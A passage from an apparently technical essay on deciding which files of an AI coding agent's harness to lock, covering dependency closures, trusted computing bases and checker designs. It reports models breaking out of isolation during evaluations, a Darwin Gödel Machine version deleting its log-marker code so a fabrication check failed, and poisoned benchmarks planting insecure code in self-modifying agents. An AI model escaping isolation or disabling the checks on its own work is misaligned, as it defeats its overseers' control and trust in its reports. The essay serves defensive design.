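| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
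| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands, an open-source harness, had by far the lowest rates with every model. Qu and colleagues attribute this to its policy of asking before it continues, whereas the other three ran in more permissive modes. This caution apparently didn't make it less successful, although its figures exclude runs that timed out.

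The comparison can't isolate the effect of that policy, because the four products also differ in their prompts, tools and context code. A cleaner test would switch the policy on and off within one harness. Still, if the explanation is even partly right, one line in a settings file could matter more for safety than most of the system prompt.

### Model routing

A change to `model_routes.yaml` leaves every prompt and tool unchanged but gives them to a different model, which may interpret them differently. None of these experiments edited a routing file, but the table shows the effect of a similar change, since each row uses a different model with the same harness.

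In Claude Code, moving a task from MiniMax-M2.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would more than double the rate of out-of-scope actions, but in Codex CLI, Sonnet had the lowest rate of the three models. A team therefore can't rank models by safety once and let the agent switch freely among the safest ones, because the ranking may not hold in the team's own harness.

A harness can also solve fewer tasks with a stronger model. Shah and Kathrotia's fully rewritten harness solved 42.5% of the held-out tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model it was built around, and 30.0% with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. They suggest that Argon's longer reasoning added to a context that the harness never shortened.

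Teams may not know which model is running. Dhuri had named the models in a plan published in advance, but the command that started Codex CLI didn't specify one, so the agent used its default. Gemini CLI's records listed two models for each of 62 steps. Dhuri found these substitutions by reading the agents' logs. A team that wants its safety tests to apply to the product it releases needs similar logs, because a default can change the model without anyone editing `model_routes.yaml`.

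### How much one edit matters

The largest safety effect reported so far is a 100-fold drop in break-ins in an OpenAI test that used a production harness and system prompt, which changed almost everything at once. According to Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI developed the test after its models bypassed isolation controls during evaluations in July 2026 and broke into parts of its research infrastructure and into outside systems. Those evaluations ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products.

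This result doesn't show which files a team should lock, because the improvement might come from the wording of the prompt, limits enforced in code, or both. If the enforced limits produced nearly all of it, the prompt could stay open to edits, but if the prompt did, deleting one paragraph might undo most of the benefit. The ratio also doesn't show how much risk remains. A 100-fold fall could be from 10% of runs to 0.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.001%, and a company would want very different precautions in each case.

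Ordinary maintenance probably affected how often Qwen Code solved tasks. Across 35 releases with the model fixed, the solve rate ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant trend, while token use per task rose by more than 70% between the earliest and latest releases. The two runs of each task agreed about 88% of the time, so chance probably explains some of the variation but not all of it.

In the release that more than doubled token use, a feature for translating the interface and the model's output added thousands of lines of code and also altered the system prompt. The feature coincided with the largest change in the study, but how much it contributed is unknown. A reviewer who saw "translation" in the title would have had little reason to expect it to affect the agent's work.

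Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found that changes to context management and to the layer that communicates with the model most often accompanied a drop in quality, while changes to security components were mostly neutral. A bug-fixing benchmark can't detect a loosened permission, so a team that ranked its files by their effect on quality would wrongly put its security code near the bottom. Teams can use success data to find which files change the agent's work, but not to tell which of those changes are dangerous.

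The effect of a single sentence is even harder to measure. Zhang and colleagues took a set of 18 rules and removed them one at a time, testing each version on 35 tasks. For 11 of the rules, the number of solved tasks changed by at most one. Removing "do not refactor unrelated code" reduced the number by seven, which would be a very large effect for one sentence, but with 18 comparisons it could be luck. The researchers also found that all the rules that helped were prohibitions and all the rules that hurt were positive instructions. This would be a useful guide for reviewers if it held up, but the pattern weakens when the researchers count only the larger effects.

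A team could try to settle such questions by testing every edit in its own harness, but small effects take many runs to detect. In Qu and colleagues' hand-picked scenarios, the effect was large enough that 76 pairs of runs were sufficient. Under more varied conditions, they found an effect of 2.6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size in out-of-scope actions, from 10% to 12.6%, a team would need roughly 2,300 runs of each version. Shah and Kathrotia's entire search for a better harness took 100 runs. Few teams will do thousands of runs each time an agent changes a sentence, so for most edits they will have to judge the risk from what the file does and what depends on it.

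## How far influence reaches through dependencies, build scripts and test data

To find every file that can influence its protected properties, a team has to trace links through the repository. It can start with the files that directly carry those properties, add every file that can influence one of them, and repeat for the newly added files until a round adds nothing new. The result is the dependency closure of the starting files.

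File *x* has an arrow to file *y* if some edit to *x* could change what *y* does or whether *y*'s output takes effect. For a set of files *S*, *D*(*S*) is *S* plus every file with an arrow to a file in *S*. The closure of *S* is the set reached by applying *D* repeatedly until it adds no new files, which must happen eventually because the repository has a limited number of files. An arrow counts the same whether one in a thousand edits to *x* would affect *y* or every edit would.

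### Fifteen of sixteen entries

In the sample repository, six entries directly enforce limits or produce records and grades: `permission_check.py`, `permissions.yaml`, `sandbox_profile`, `logger.py`, `grader.py` and `safety_tests/`. Tracing backward from these six gives the following additions.

| Round | Entry added | How it can influence the set so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `agent_loop.py` | Has to call the permission check and report events to the logger |
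| 1 | `tool_schemas.json` | Sets the tool names and arguments that the permission rules have to match |
| 1 | `log_schema.json` | Determines which facts a log record can hold |
| 1 | `requirements.lock` | Chooses the outside code that runs alongside the check and the grader |
| 1 | `build.sh` | Decides which version of each file ends up in the running program |
| 2 | `system_prompt.md` | Shapes the model output that the loop acts on |
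| 2 | `context_builder.py` | Same, by selecting what the model sees |
| 2 | `compactor.py` | Same, by shortening what the model sees |
| 2 | `model_routes.yaml` | Same, by choosing the model |

The first round of tracing expands the set from six entries to eleven, and the second expands it to fifteen. A third round adds nothing, leaving out only `ui_theme.css`, which is excluded only because the trace doesn't cover people. If a person's approval counts as part of the permission check, a theme that hides approval warnings can influence that check, so the file belongs in the set, which then includes the whole repository.

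Starting with fewer files to protect doesn't shrink the closure much. Suppose the team cares only about `permission_check.py`. The first round adds the check's rules, the loop, the tool definitions, the libraries and the build script. It also adds `sandbox_profile`, since a loose sandbox could let a command overwrite the check, and `grader.py` and `safety_tests/`, since they help decide which edits to the check survive, for a total of nine entries. The second round adds the four entries that shape the model's output and, if the grader reads the logs, the two logging entries. The closure is then the same fifteen entries. Shah and Kathrotia write that harness components are so tightly coupled that a flaw in one quickly cascades into the others, and a trace of this kind picks up all of that coupling.

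The least obvious of these arrows already have real examples in ordinary software.

### Build tools and test files

A reviewer who reads `permission_check.py` learns what the source code does, but users run whatever `build.sh` made from it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, demonstrated how much the two can differ. He used a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run.

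Thompson first altered the C compiler so that it recognized the source code of the Unix login program and compiled it wrongly. The resulting login program accepted both the user's real password and one that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed the alteration, so he added a second one, which recognized the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations when compiling it. After compiling the altered source once, he could restore the clean source, and every compiler built from it with the altered compiler would still contain both alterations.

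Thompson gives a harmless example of a program keeping something its source code doesn't contain. To make a compiler recognize the symbol `\v` as a vertical tab, a programmer writes the tab's character code, 11, into the compiler's source. After compiling it once, the programmer can replace the 11 with `\v`, because the new compiler already translates `\v` to 11. The number then passes from each compiler to the next, although no source file mentions it.

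Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code, and said he could have used an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode instead of a compiler. The count of fifteen for the sample repository is therefore too low, because `build.sh` relies on a compiler or interpreter and an operating system, none of which are among the sixteen entries.

Thompson's lecture described a demonstration, but the backdoor in xz, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, was a real attack carried out through test data. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes how he found it. Remote logins on his test machines were using too much processor time, and a login attempt that should have failed in 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He traced the delay to the two latest versions of xz.

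In the xz attack, the attacker hid most of the malicious code in files that looked like damaged or compressed test samples. In the first of the two compromised versions, no test used these files. A disguised line in the build script extracted their contents, and the build then added ready-made machine code to the xz library, as *The xz attack shell script* (2024) explains. The attacker put the disguised line only in the release archives from which Linux distributions build their packages, not in the project's public repository.

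The target was `sshd`, the program that handles remote logins. `sshd` doesn't itself use xz, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to notify systemd, the software that starts and supervises other programs, and systemd's library depends on the xz library. So the influence ran from a test file to a build script, then to the xz library, systemd's library and finally `sshd`. OSV's *CVE-2024-3094* (2024), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a severity of 10.0, the highest possible score.

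A list of a login server's safety-relevant parts probably would not have included a compression library's test samples. In the sample repository, the matching path runs from `safety_tests/` through `build.sh` to everything else. Locking the repository's files would also have missed part of the attack, because the release archive differed from the repository. Freund thought the person who committed the files was probably involved, given weeks of activity that included attempts to hide the backdoor's side effects. The case is therefore weak evidence about accidents, since honest maintenance would be unlikely to produce such a chain by chance.

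### Packages from outside

Updating `requirements.lock` is the kind of chore that teams like to hand to an agent, but on November 17, 2026, it could have installed malicious code. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that someone uploaded a malicious version of `agent-framework` to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, at 20:35 UTC and a second one 33 minutes later. Both were gone by about 21:30. `agent-framework` is Microsoft's package for building AI agents and gets around 41,000 downloads a week.

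The malicious versions installed a small file that Python processes at startup, so the code in it ran whenever any Python program started in that environment, even if no program ever imported `agent-framework`. A trace of import statements would not have linked this package to `permission_check.py` or `grader.py`, yet its code would have run each time either of them did. The code only collected passwords, access tokens and cloud credentials and sent them to the attacker, but code with the same access could have changed the result of a permission check.

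The damage was probably limited, because the free web service that received the stolen data captured at most 50 submissions. The cause is still unconfirmed, but the attacker may have uploaded the package directly, since the official repository contained neither the malicious code nor a matching release. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft closed the repository as a precaution and gave no date for reopening it.

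A team whose `requirements.lock` pinned version 1.26.0 would have been safe that evening until something edited the file. A one-digit change to 1.26.1 would have exposed the team, and no reviewer could have seen the problem by reading the edit.

An earlier compromise started in the build process. LiteLLM is a package that lets programs call many companies' models through one interface. In March 2026, two malicious versions of it were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the probable origin to Trivy, a security scanner that ran whenever the team built its software. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* add that the team had not pinned the scanner to a specific version, and that a compromised copy could read credentials that also gave access to the release process. The scanner could therefore affect everything the team published.

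Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM. Agent frameworks and other tools installed it as a dependency without specifying a version. LiteLLM's official container image, which pins every dependency to a fixed version, was unaffected. Outside packages still have influence when their versions are pinned, but it enters through one file, `requirements.lock`.

### Log markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine

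These attackers were people, but in one research system the agent itself found a way to influence its evaluator. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code, tests each new version on coding tasks and tends to build on the versions that score best. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues describe trying to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools, such as a test runner, that it had never run. They scored each version by checking for these false claims, using special markers in the log that indicated tool use.

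One version of the agent scored well by removing the code in its own harness that wrote the markers, although its instructions told it not to. It didn't change the check itself, but without the markers the check could no longer detect fabricated tool use. The sample repository has the same kind of dependency, shown by the arrow from `logger.py` and `log_schema.json` to `grader.py`. If a team locked only the grader, an agent could still undermine it by changing those two files.

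This is a single case from a system that selects versions by score, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it makes the earlier example of a renamed log field seem less contrived. The optimizer didn't need hostile intent or knowledge of which file names people consider sensitive.

### Poisoned benchmarks and self-modifying agents

A self-modifying agent also depends on the tasks it practices on, which may not be in its repository. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested whether an outsider could use those tasks to plant a lasting flaw. They assumed an attacker who could supply the benchmark, including its scoring, but couldn't edit the agent, its harness or its model. They counted the attack as successful if later versions of the agent wrote insecure code for ordinary users.

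They tried this on three research systems:

- The Darwin Gödel Machine writes new tools and other code for itself.
- The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, edits the instructions of its coding agent, and a committee of three model-based reviewers examines each proposal.
- Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, has one agent that does tasks and another that rewrites the first one's instructions and its own.

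The main poisoned benchmark had five programming tasks that an agent could pass only by turning off the check that a secure website is what it claims to be. Turning it off is sometimes legitimate, for example on a company's internal servers, but doing so habitually lets an eavesdropper impersonate any website. After the agents had gone through several generations of self-modification, Roesner and Kohno gave each one ten ordinary tasks, three times each, none of which called for turning the check off.

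| System | Model | Insecure solutions out of 30, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 |

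None of the agents wrote insecure solutions in eight comparison runs on a clean version of the benchmark, so the poisoned tasks almost certainly caused the contaminated agents to write insecure code. These agents also wrote insecure code in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions on larger tasks that only happened to involve a web connection, such as installing a package or fetching a user's picture.

The Darwin Gödel Machine results don't count as successes for an attacker who controls only the benchmark, because Roesner and Kohno also changed the system's prompt, which such an attacker could not have done. In preliminary experiments with the original system, the attack didn't get started because the prompt for the improvement step favored general abilities over fixes for particular tasks. They replaced some of those instructions with encouragement to write reusable code for recurring problems. SICA and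 Hyperagents needed no comparable change, although the researchers did fix a leak in Hyperagents that had let the agent find the answers in the project's version history.

The original prompt seems to have protected the Darwin Gödel Machine by accident. Its designers wanted to keep the agent from specializing too much in the benchmark and weren't thinking about security. A maintenance agent that rewrote this prompt for better scores could easily remove the protection, and a reviewer would see only a change in advice about tool design. The three systems differ in much more than this prompt, however, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

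SICA's review committee did not block the insecure setting. In the runs with Qwen, all three reviewers endorsed making it universal and objected only on grounds of complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet, the agent that proposed changes recognized the setting as a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it, but the committee only asked for simpler wording, and the setting remained. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer with instructions to veto anything insecure. It approved the first proposal, reasoning that the insecure setting was confined to test environments, and half of the ordinary tasks then had insecure solutions. It rejected the next generation's proposal, and all the solutions after that were safe. A reviewer that sees the same scores as the agent can adopt the same reasoning.

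Roesner and Kohno also let one contaminated agent from each system keep modifying itself on different benchmarks to see whether the flaw would disappear.

| Benchmark used afterward | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tasks again | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Clean version of the tasks | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General security benchmark with one relevant task added | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
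| Tasks designed to penalize this flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Removing the poisoned tasks changed almost nothing, because code that skips the check still works on ordinary websites and no test penalized it. The general security benchmark failed because its added task didn't mention secure connections. The flaw often had no effect on that task, so the agent passed about half the time without losing it. Only tasks built with knowledge of the flaw made a large difference. Even with those tasks, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction completely. SICA kept a milder version, and the modified Darwin Gödel Machine kept its insecure tool alongside a new safe one.

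The attack doesn't work for every flaw. Roesner and Kohno dropped three of their first five candidates after preliminary tests. A fourth, a hidden backdoor in code that handles records, spread in only one run, to 12 of 30 solutions. Two flaws they designed later worked better. One of them, which skips the check on a signed login token, appeared in 15 to 43 of 48 solutions, depending on the system.

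The samples are also smaller than they look in the tables, because each condition had only one or two evolutions, and thirty solutions from one evolved agent all test the same agent. Every task in the main benchmark was poisoned, so it is unknown whether a few bad tasks among thousands would have the same effect. But the unmodified systems wrote insecure code after all five poisoned runs, so practice tasks do affect later behavior, and in those runs the effect was very strong.

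### Slicing and the claim that everything counts

Test samples can affect a login server and practice tasks can affect a user's code, but these cases don't show that everything in software influences everything else. Researchers have used program slicing to measure how far influence spreads in ordinary programs. A backward slice starts from one value at one point in a program and keeps only the statements that could affect it.

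A slice is a dependency closure made of statements instead of files. A statement belongs to the slice for a value if it has a data link, meaning it computes something the value uses, or a control link, meaning it decides whether another statement in the slice runs. Suppose `permission_check.py` computes a variable `allowed` and also writes a message for the user. The slice for `allowed` includes the lines that look up the rule and the `if` statement that chooses which rule to look up, but not the lines that format the message.

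*An Empirical Study of Static Program Slice Size* (Binkley, Gold and Harman, 2007) computed all the slices of 43 programs, the largest of which had 136,000 lines. With the most precise method used, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. So at least two-thirds of the code in a typical program could not affect a typical point in it by any route the method recognizes. Slices also tend to overstate influence, since they include statements that could matter in principle but never do in practice.

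The sample repository's closure covers 94% of its entries, and part of the gap between that figure and the average program slice comes from how the trace was done. Binkley and colleagues found that slices made of whole functions were a third larger than slices made of statements, which would raise the average to a little over 40% of the program. The trace used whole files, which are coarser still, so if one line of `context_builder.py` matters, the entire file enters the closure. The trace also started from six places at once and included the build script and outside libraries, which a slicer normally treats as given.

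A slice can also be too small, because slicing finds the links that programmers wrote into the code, and attackers may use others. A slicer run on the public xz repository would have found no path from the test samples to the library, because the line that connected them was only in the release archive. The malicious file in `agent-framework` needed no import statement for a slicer to follow.

### Why no tool can settle every edit

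Tracing shows only that an edit could matter. A team would prefer a tool that checks whether a proposed edit breaks a protected property, but it is mathematically impossible for such a tool to be right about every edit.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to any behavioral property that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a property such as "never runs a tool call without a permission check".

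Suppose an edit to `agent_loop.py` makes the harness run some program *P* first and then, once *P* has stopped, handle tool calls without the check. The property holds if *P* runs forever, because the harness never reaches a tool call, and fails if *P* stops. A tool that could judge every edit could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

The theorem rules out only a tool that classifies every edit without ever erring or abstaining. A tool that can return "possibly" can handle every edit safely, though it will flag some harmless ones. Most real edits are also far simpler than the one in the proof. For example, a program that accepts only changes replacing one valid color code in `ui_theme.css` with another doesn't need to solve Turing's problem.

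### What the model does to the trace

The more serious obstacle to slicing an agent harness is its language model. When a slicer reaches a call to an ordinary function, it can analyze the function's code to find which inputs affect which outputs. It can't do this for a model, whose behavior comes from billions of numerical weights. Any word in the model's input might affect any word in its output, so the slicer can only safely assume that all of them do.

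That assumption adds everything that reaches the model's input to the trace, including the system prompt, the tool definitions, the summaries from `compactor.py`, the user's files and any web page the agent has opened. This is why the second round added four entries at once. The slices that Binkley and colleagues measured could stay small because much of an ordinary program has no path to a given value. In a harness, much of the code exists to prepare text for one function that mixes it all together.

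The output is just as hard to trace. A model's reply may contain a shell command, which a slicer treats as a plain string. Static analysis can't determine which files the command will touch, because the model writes it during the run. If the agent may edit its own harness, the reply can change any file that isn't locked. The system prompt then influences the reply, the reply can change `context_builder.py`, and `context_builder.py` influences the next reply. Each file in this loop can influence every other, so it hardly matters where the trace begins. This is largely why the narrower starting point of `permission_check.py` gave the same fifteen entries.

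For an agent that can edit its own harness, it is roughly correct to say that nearly everything is safety-relevant, if that means some path of influence exists. A lock or another barrier can cut some of these paths, but tracing the code more carefully cannot, because the uncertainty is about what the model will do.

### Possible, likely and large influence

An arrow in the closure shows that influence is possible, but not how likely an edit is to have that influence or how much harm would follow. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, the closure would be identical whichever model the modified Darwin Gödel Machine used, with an arrow running to it from the poisoned tasks. Yet every ordinary solution was insecure with Qwen, while none was with gpt-oss-120b, because that model never used the tools it had written, including one that was insecure by default.

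An honest edit is usually less likely to affect files further along a chain. Suppose that one careless edit in ten to a first file disturbs a second, and that one such disturbance in ten affects a third. If the steps are independent, about one edit in a hundred affects the third file, and about one in ten thousand gets through four such steps. A long chain therefore gives some protection against accidents, but very little against search. An attacker picks an edit that passes every step, as in the xz case, where a five-part chain worked as the attacker intended. An optimizer that selects edits by score can find such an edit too.

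The arrows into `permission_check.py` differ in both respects. The ratings below are judgments about the sample repository, and a team would have to make its own.

| Entry | How an edit could undermine the permission check | Chance that ordinary maintenance does this | Harm if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agent_loop.py` | The new code runs some tool calls without the check | Moderate, in any rewrite of tool handling | Very large, since the check no longer applies to those calls |
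| `tool_schemas.json` | A renamed tool no longer matches the rule that restricts it | Moderate | Limited to that tool, or none if the harness denies unknown tools |
| `requirements.lock` | A new library version contains malicious code | Low for any one update | Very large, since the code runs next to the check |
| `compactor.py` | The model forgets a restriction and requests different actions | High that requests change | None to the check, which still examines every request |
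| `ui_theme.css` | A person approves a warning without being able to read it | Very low | Large for the commands approved that way |

Most edits to `requirements.lock` don't affect the check, but a rare one could defeat it completely. Edits to `compactor.py` constantly change what the agent asks to do, but none of them stops the check from working. If the protected property were a user's restrictions instead, `compactor.py` would move to the top of the table.

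## Where trust can stop

The dependency closure includes fifteen of the sixteen entries because it counts every route by which an edit could matter. Some of those routes pass through a separate check before the edit can do harm. For example, an edit to `compactor.py` can change what the agent asks to do, but a working permission check examines the new request just as it would have the old one. If the trace could stop at such checks, the list would be shorter. The strongest candidate for a principled rule is therefore to lock the parts that enforce limits, grade work or keep records, along with everything that can influence them without passing an independent check.

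A check on a part's output is independent if the part cannot influence the check. To apply the rule, a team traces arrows backward as before, but skips the arrow from *x* to *y* if everything *x* can do to *y* has to pass an independent check that catches every violation of the protected property. The team then adds the check's own files to the set and continues the trace from them until a round adds nothing new.

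Without that last step, the rule would be easy to abuse. A team could exempt `build.sh` because a test examines its output, even though `build.sh` also builds the test.

The check doesn't have to show that *x* works well. `permission_check.py` can't detect whether a new compactor drops the user's instructions, but it doesn't need to if the protected property is that no tool call runs without a permission check.

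### The reference monitor

Half of this rule comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though any of them might write a hostile program. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

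The mechanism must be tamper-proof, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Anderson argued that any programs allowed to skip the check become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. This is why the closure includes `agent_loop.py`. It decides whether to call the permission check, so it is effectively part of that check.

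One of the report's examples is a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that restriction switched off, even when working for a user, so some accesses went unchecked. The Air Force could have counted the operating system as part of the checking mechanism, but GCOS III had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely.

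Security engineers use the term trusted computing base, or TCB, for the parts of a system that must work correctly for a stated security property to hold. "Trusted" means people have to rely on these parts, whether or not the parts are reliable. A fault outside the TCB can't break the property, so a smaller TCB leaves less to verify and lock.

In his report, Anderson also asked developers of security software either to certify that their compilers contain no hidden trapdoors or to verify the compilers' output independently. The second option is an early form of the stopping rule, and it predates Thompson's lecture on compilers by twelve years.

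### Tool qualification in aviation

Aircraft makers have the same problem with their tools. A fault in a compiler, a code generator or a test program could put an error into the software that flies the plane, or hide one. Makers therefore have to "qualify" some tools by producing evidence that each is reliable enough for its use on a particular aircraft. The usual standard is DO-330, from 2011. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, accepts it as a method of qualification.

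The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that a maker must qualify a tool that replaces or automates a required step, unless someone verifies the output independently of the tool. Most projects don't qualify their compiler, for example, because they test the finished program. By contrast, a tool that turns diagrams into source code for the most critical software has to meet 76 objectives if nobody compares the code with the diagrams.

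The standard is much less strict for tools that can miss an error but can't introduce one. Most of these tools have to meet only 14 objectives, and the maker doesn't need evidence about how they were developed.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains when a tool used to build another tool must itself be qualified. If a code generator needs qualification, so does any tool that could introduce an error into it, at the same level, unless someone verifies that tool's output. This requirement ends at the 14-objective level, where the tools used to make a tool need no qualification.

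The exemption for verified output can also apply to an agent harness, but the leniency toward testing tools is risky there. Trivy, a security scanner, was probably the way into LiteLLM's releases, even though a scanner should do nothing worse than miss a problem. The errors a grader misses also matter more when an optimizer uses the grader's scores to select edits.

The aviation rule is also mainly about honest mistakes. Tests of a finished program have a good chance of exposing a compiler that gets arithmetic wrong, but they would almost certainly miss Thompson's compiler, because no tester would happen to type the secret password. Whether a test counts as an independent check depends on whether the team is guarding against mistakes or deliberate tampering.

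### From fifteen entries to seven

The team can't apply the rule to the sample repository as it stands, because the repository has almost no independent checks. The team first has to change the design to create them.

| Change to the design | Entries that leave the set | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15 |
| The permission check and logger run in a separate process that every tool call must pass | `agent_loop.py`, `system_prompt.md`, `context_builder.py`, `compactor.py`, `model_routes.yaml` | 10 |
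| That process has its own copy of the tool formats | `tool_schemas.json` | 9 |
| The team builds that process separately | `requirements.lock`, `build.sh` | 7 |

Suppose the team moves the permission check and the logger into a separate process, the checker, with its own user account. The operating system blocks the loop from reaching files, the network and other programs directly. The loop can only send a request to the checker, which compares it with the rules, logs it and runs the tool in the sandbox.

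If an edited loop fails to send the request, no tool runs. The loop can still waste time or make bad requests, but it can't bypass the check. The four entries that shape the model's output affect only what the agent asks to do, so they can be removed from the set too. The agent's edits to its own harness are also tool calls, so the checker can block any that touch a locked file.

The logger also improves, because it records the calls it handles instead of relying on the loop to report them. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted the code that wrote its log markers; a separate logger would have kept writing them. But it would not record what the model had read unless the model's input also went through the checker. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a design, in which model calls, tool calls and stored memory all pass through one security layer.

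`tool_schemas.json` is still in the set because the permission rules refer to tools by name. If the agent renames `delete_file` to `tidy_file`, a rule about `delete_file` may no longer apply. The team can prevent this by listing the permitted tools and their argument formats in `permissions.yaml`, which is already in the set, and having the checker reject anything that doesn't match. A bad edit to `tool_schemas.json` can then break a tool or mislead the model, but it can't create a call that the rules don't cover.

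*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) bases its Trinity design on this idea. Trinity has a fixed set of action types. The model proposes an action, a function σ allows or denies it based on the action, its arguments and the context, and a separate adapter turns approved actions into real commands. If σ is correct and every action goes through it, no output from the model can cause a denied action to run. This follows almost directly from the two assumptions, so the hard part is making them true.

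The last change the team can make is to give the checker, the logger and the grader their own short list of libraries and their own build script. Until then, `requirements.lock` and `build.sh` stay in the set because they supply the checker's libraries and produce the program that runs. After the change, a malicious package in the agent's environment, like the compromised `agent-framework` release, would no longer run alongside the checker.

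This leaves seven of the original entries: `permission_check.py`, `permissions.yaml`, `sandbox_profile`, `logger.py`, `log_schema.json`, `grader.py` and `safety_tests/`. The team also has to lock the two new build files, so the total is still nine entries, as it was before the last change. But the build files are small and should rarely change, while ordinary maintenance constantly changes the two files they replaced on the list.

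Shah and Kathrotia's narrow rule directly covers these seven files. The redesign makes that short list sufficient, which careful sorting could not have done in the original repository.

`sandbox_profile` has to stay in the TCB because the checker inspects only what the agent requests. Zou and colleagues point out that a tool can pass an inspection of its arguments and then start other programs or open files it never declared. Preventing that requires the operating system to restrict everything the tool starts. The interpreter, the operating system and the hardware also remain in the TCB, although none of them is in the repository.

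### Conduct that no check enforces

The short list of locked files depends on which property the team wants to protect. Suppose a user asks the agent to write an email that would trick a coworker into revealing a password. The agent can write the email in its reply without calling any tool, so nothing reaches the checker. Locking the seven files is therefore not enough if the team wants to preserve the agent's tendency to refuse.

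The refusal depends on everything that shapes the model's reply: the system prompt, the tool definitions, the context code, the compactor and the choice of model. It also depends on `agent_loop.py`, which carries text between the user and the model, and on the two entries that determine which version of all this code runs. These eight entries therefore return to the set. The other seven still matter because they control whether the agent can rewrite those eight and which rewrites pass testing. The set is back to fifteen entries, plus the two new build files.

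Bhattarai and Vu accept this limit in their own design. They distinguish authorization security, which prevents actions that the rules forbid, from overall safety, which also covers harm done through permitted actions. For example, Trinity won't prevent someone with permission to send emails from sending a harmful one.

Many of the security rules in Yan's sample also seemed to depend on judgment or on information that the platform lacks. For those, the stopping rule provides no stopping point unless the team can find another check on the agent's conduct.

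### What published designs trust

What belongs in an agent's TCB depends on the property being protected, which is why published designs disagree about it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and the system prompt. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime for agents that change themselves, includes much of the software around the model but doesn't rely on the model to enforce anything.

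| Design | Language models in the TCB | Other parts in the TCB | What it aims to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehghantanha's survey | The agent's own model | System prompt, sandboxes, stored credentials, the index of private documents | Data, credentials, machines and the agent's behavior |
| Trinity | None | Request parser, policy engine, data labels, tool adapters, audit log | Authorization only |
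| Agent libOS | None | Runtime, Python interpreter, storage, operating system, human approver, sometimes the interface | Actions and data that pass through the runtime |
| AgentKernel | Two classifiers, but not the agent's own model | Identity registry, security layer, adapters, part of the operating system | Identity, input, memory and actions |

Dehghantanha's choice is consistent with the same survey's description of the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before it runs, because the two statements concern different properties. A sandbox can prevent unsafe commands even if the model is bad, so preventing them doesn't require trusting the model. But the survey also lists the integrity of the agent's behavior as something to protect, meaning that the agent follows its intended goals instead of an attacker's. No sandbox can guarantee that, so the model and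 its prompt have to be right.

Trinity excludes language models because Bhattarai and Vu want a guarantee that holds even when an attacker writes some of the text the agent reads. Better training wouldn't provide that guarantee, because even a perfectly aligned model can't verify where text came from. An attacker could copy any mark of origin in the model's input.

Agent libOS has a longer list partly because Zhang counts things that other designs take for granted. The human operator is in the TCB whenever the system accepts their approval, and so is anyone who can edit the database directly. If the team switches on the graphical interface, the interface's code, packaged assets and all its outside libraries join the TCB, because they can reach the screens the operator uses. In the sample repository, this would add `ui_theme.css`, the only entry the original closure left out. A team could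 keep the file out by having the checker draw its own approval screen.

AgentKernel includes language models because fixed rules can't make some of the decisions it requires. One classifier checks incoming text for attempts to manipulate the agent. The other checks whether a proposed action fits the user's goal, and it runs only when simpler rules can't settle the matter. Zou and colleagues leave both classifiers out of their formal list of trusted parts but include them when discussing limitations, because the classifiers' decisions affect what the agent reads and does. They describe the resulting trusted computing base as large and ask whether the second classifier is necessary.

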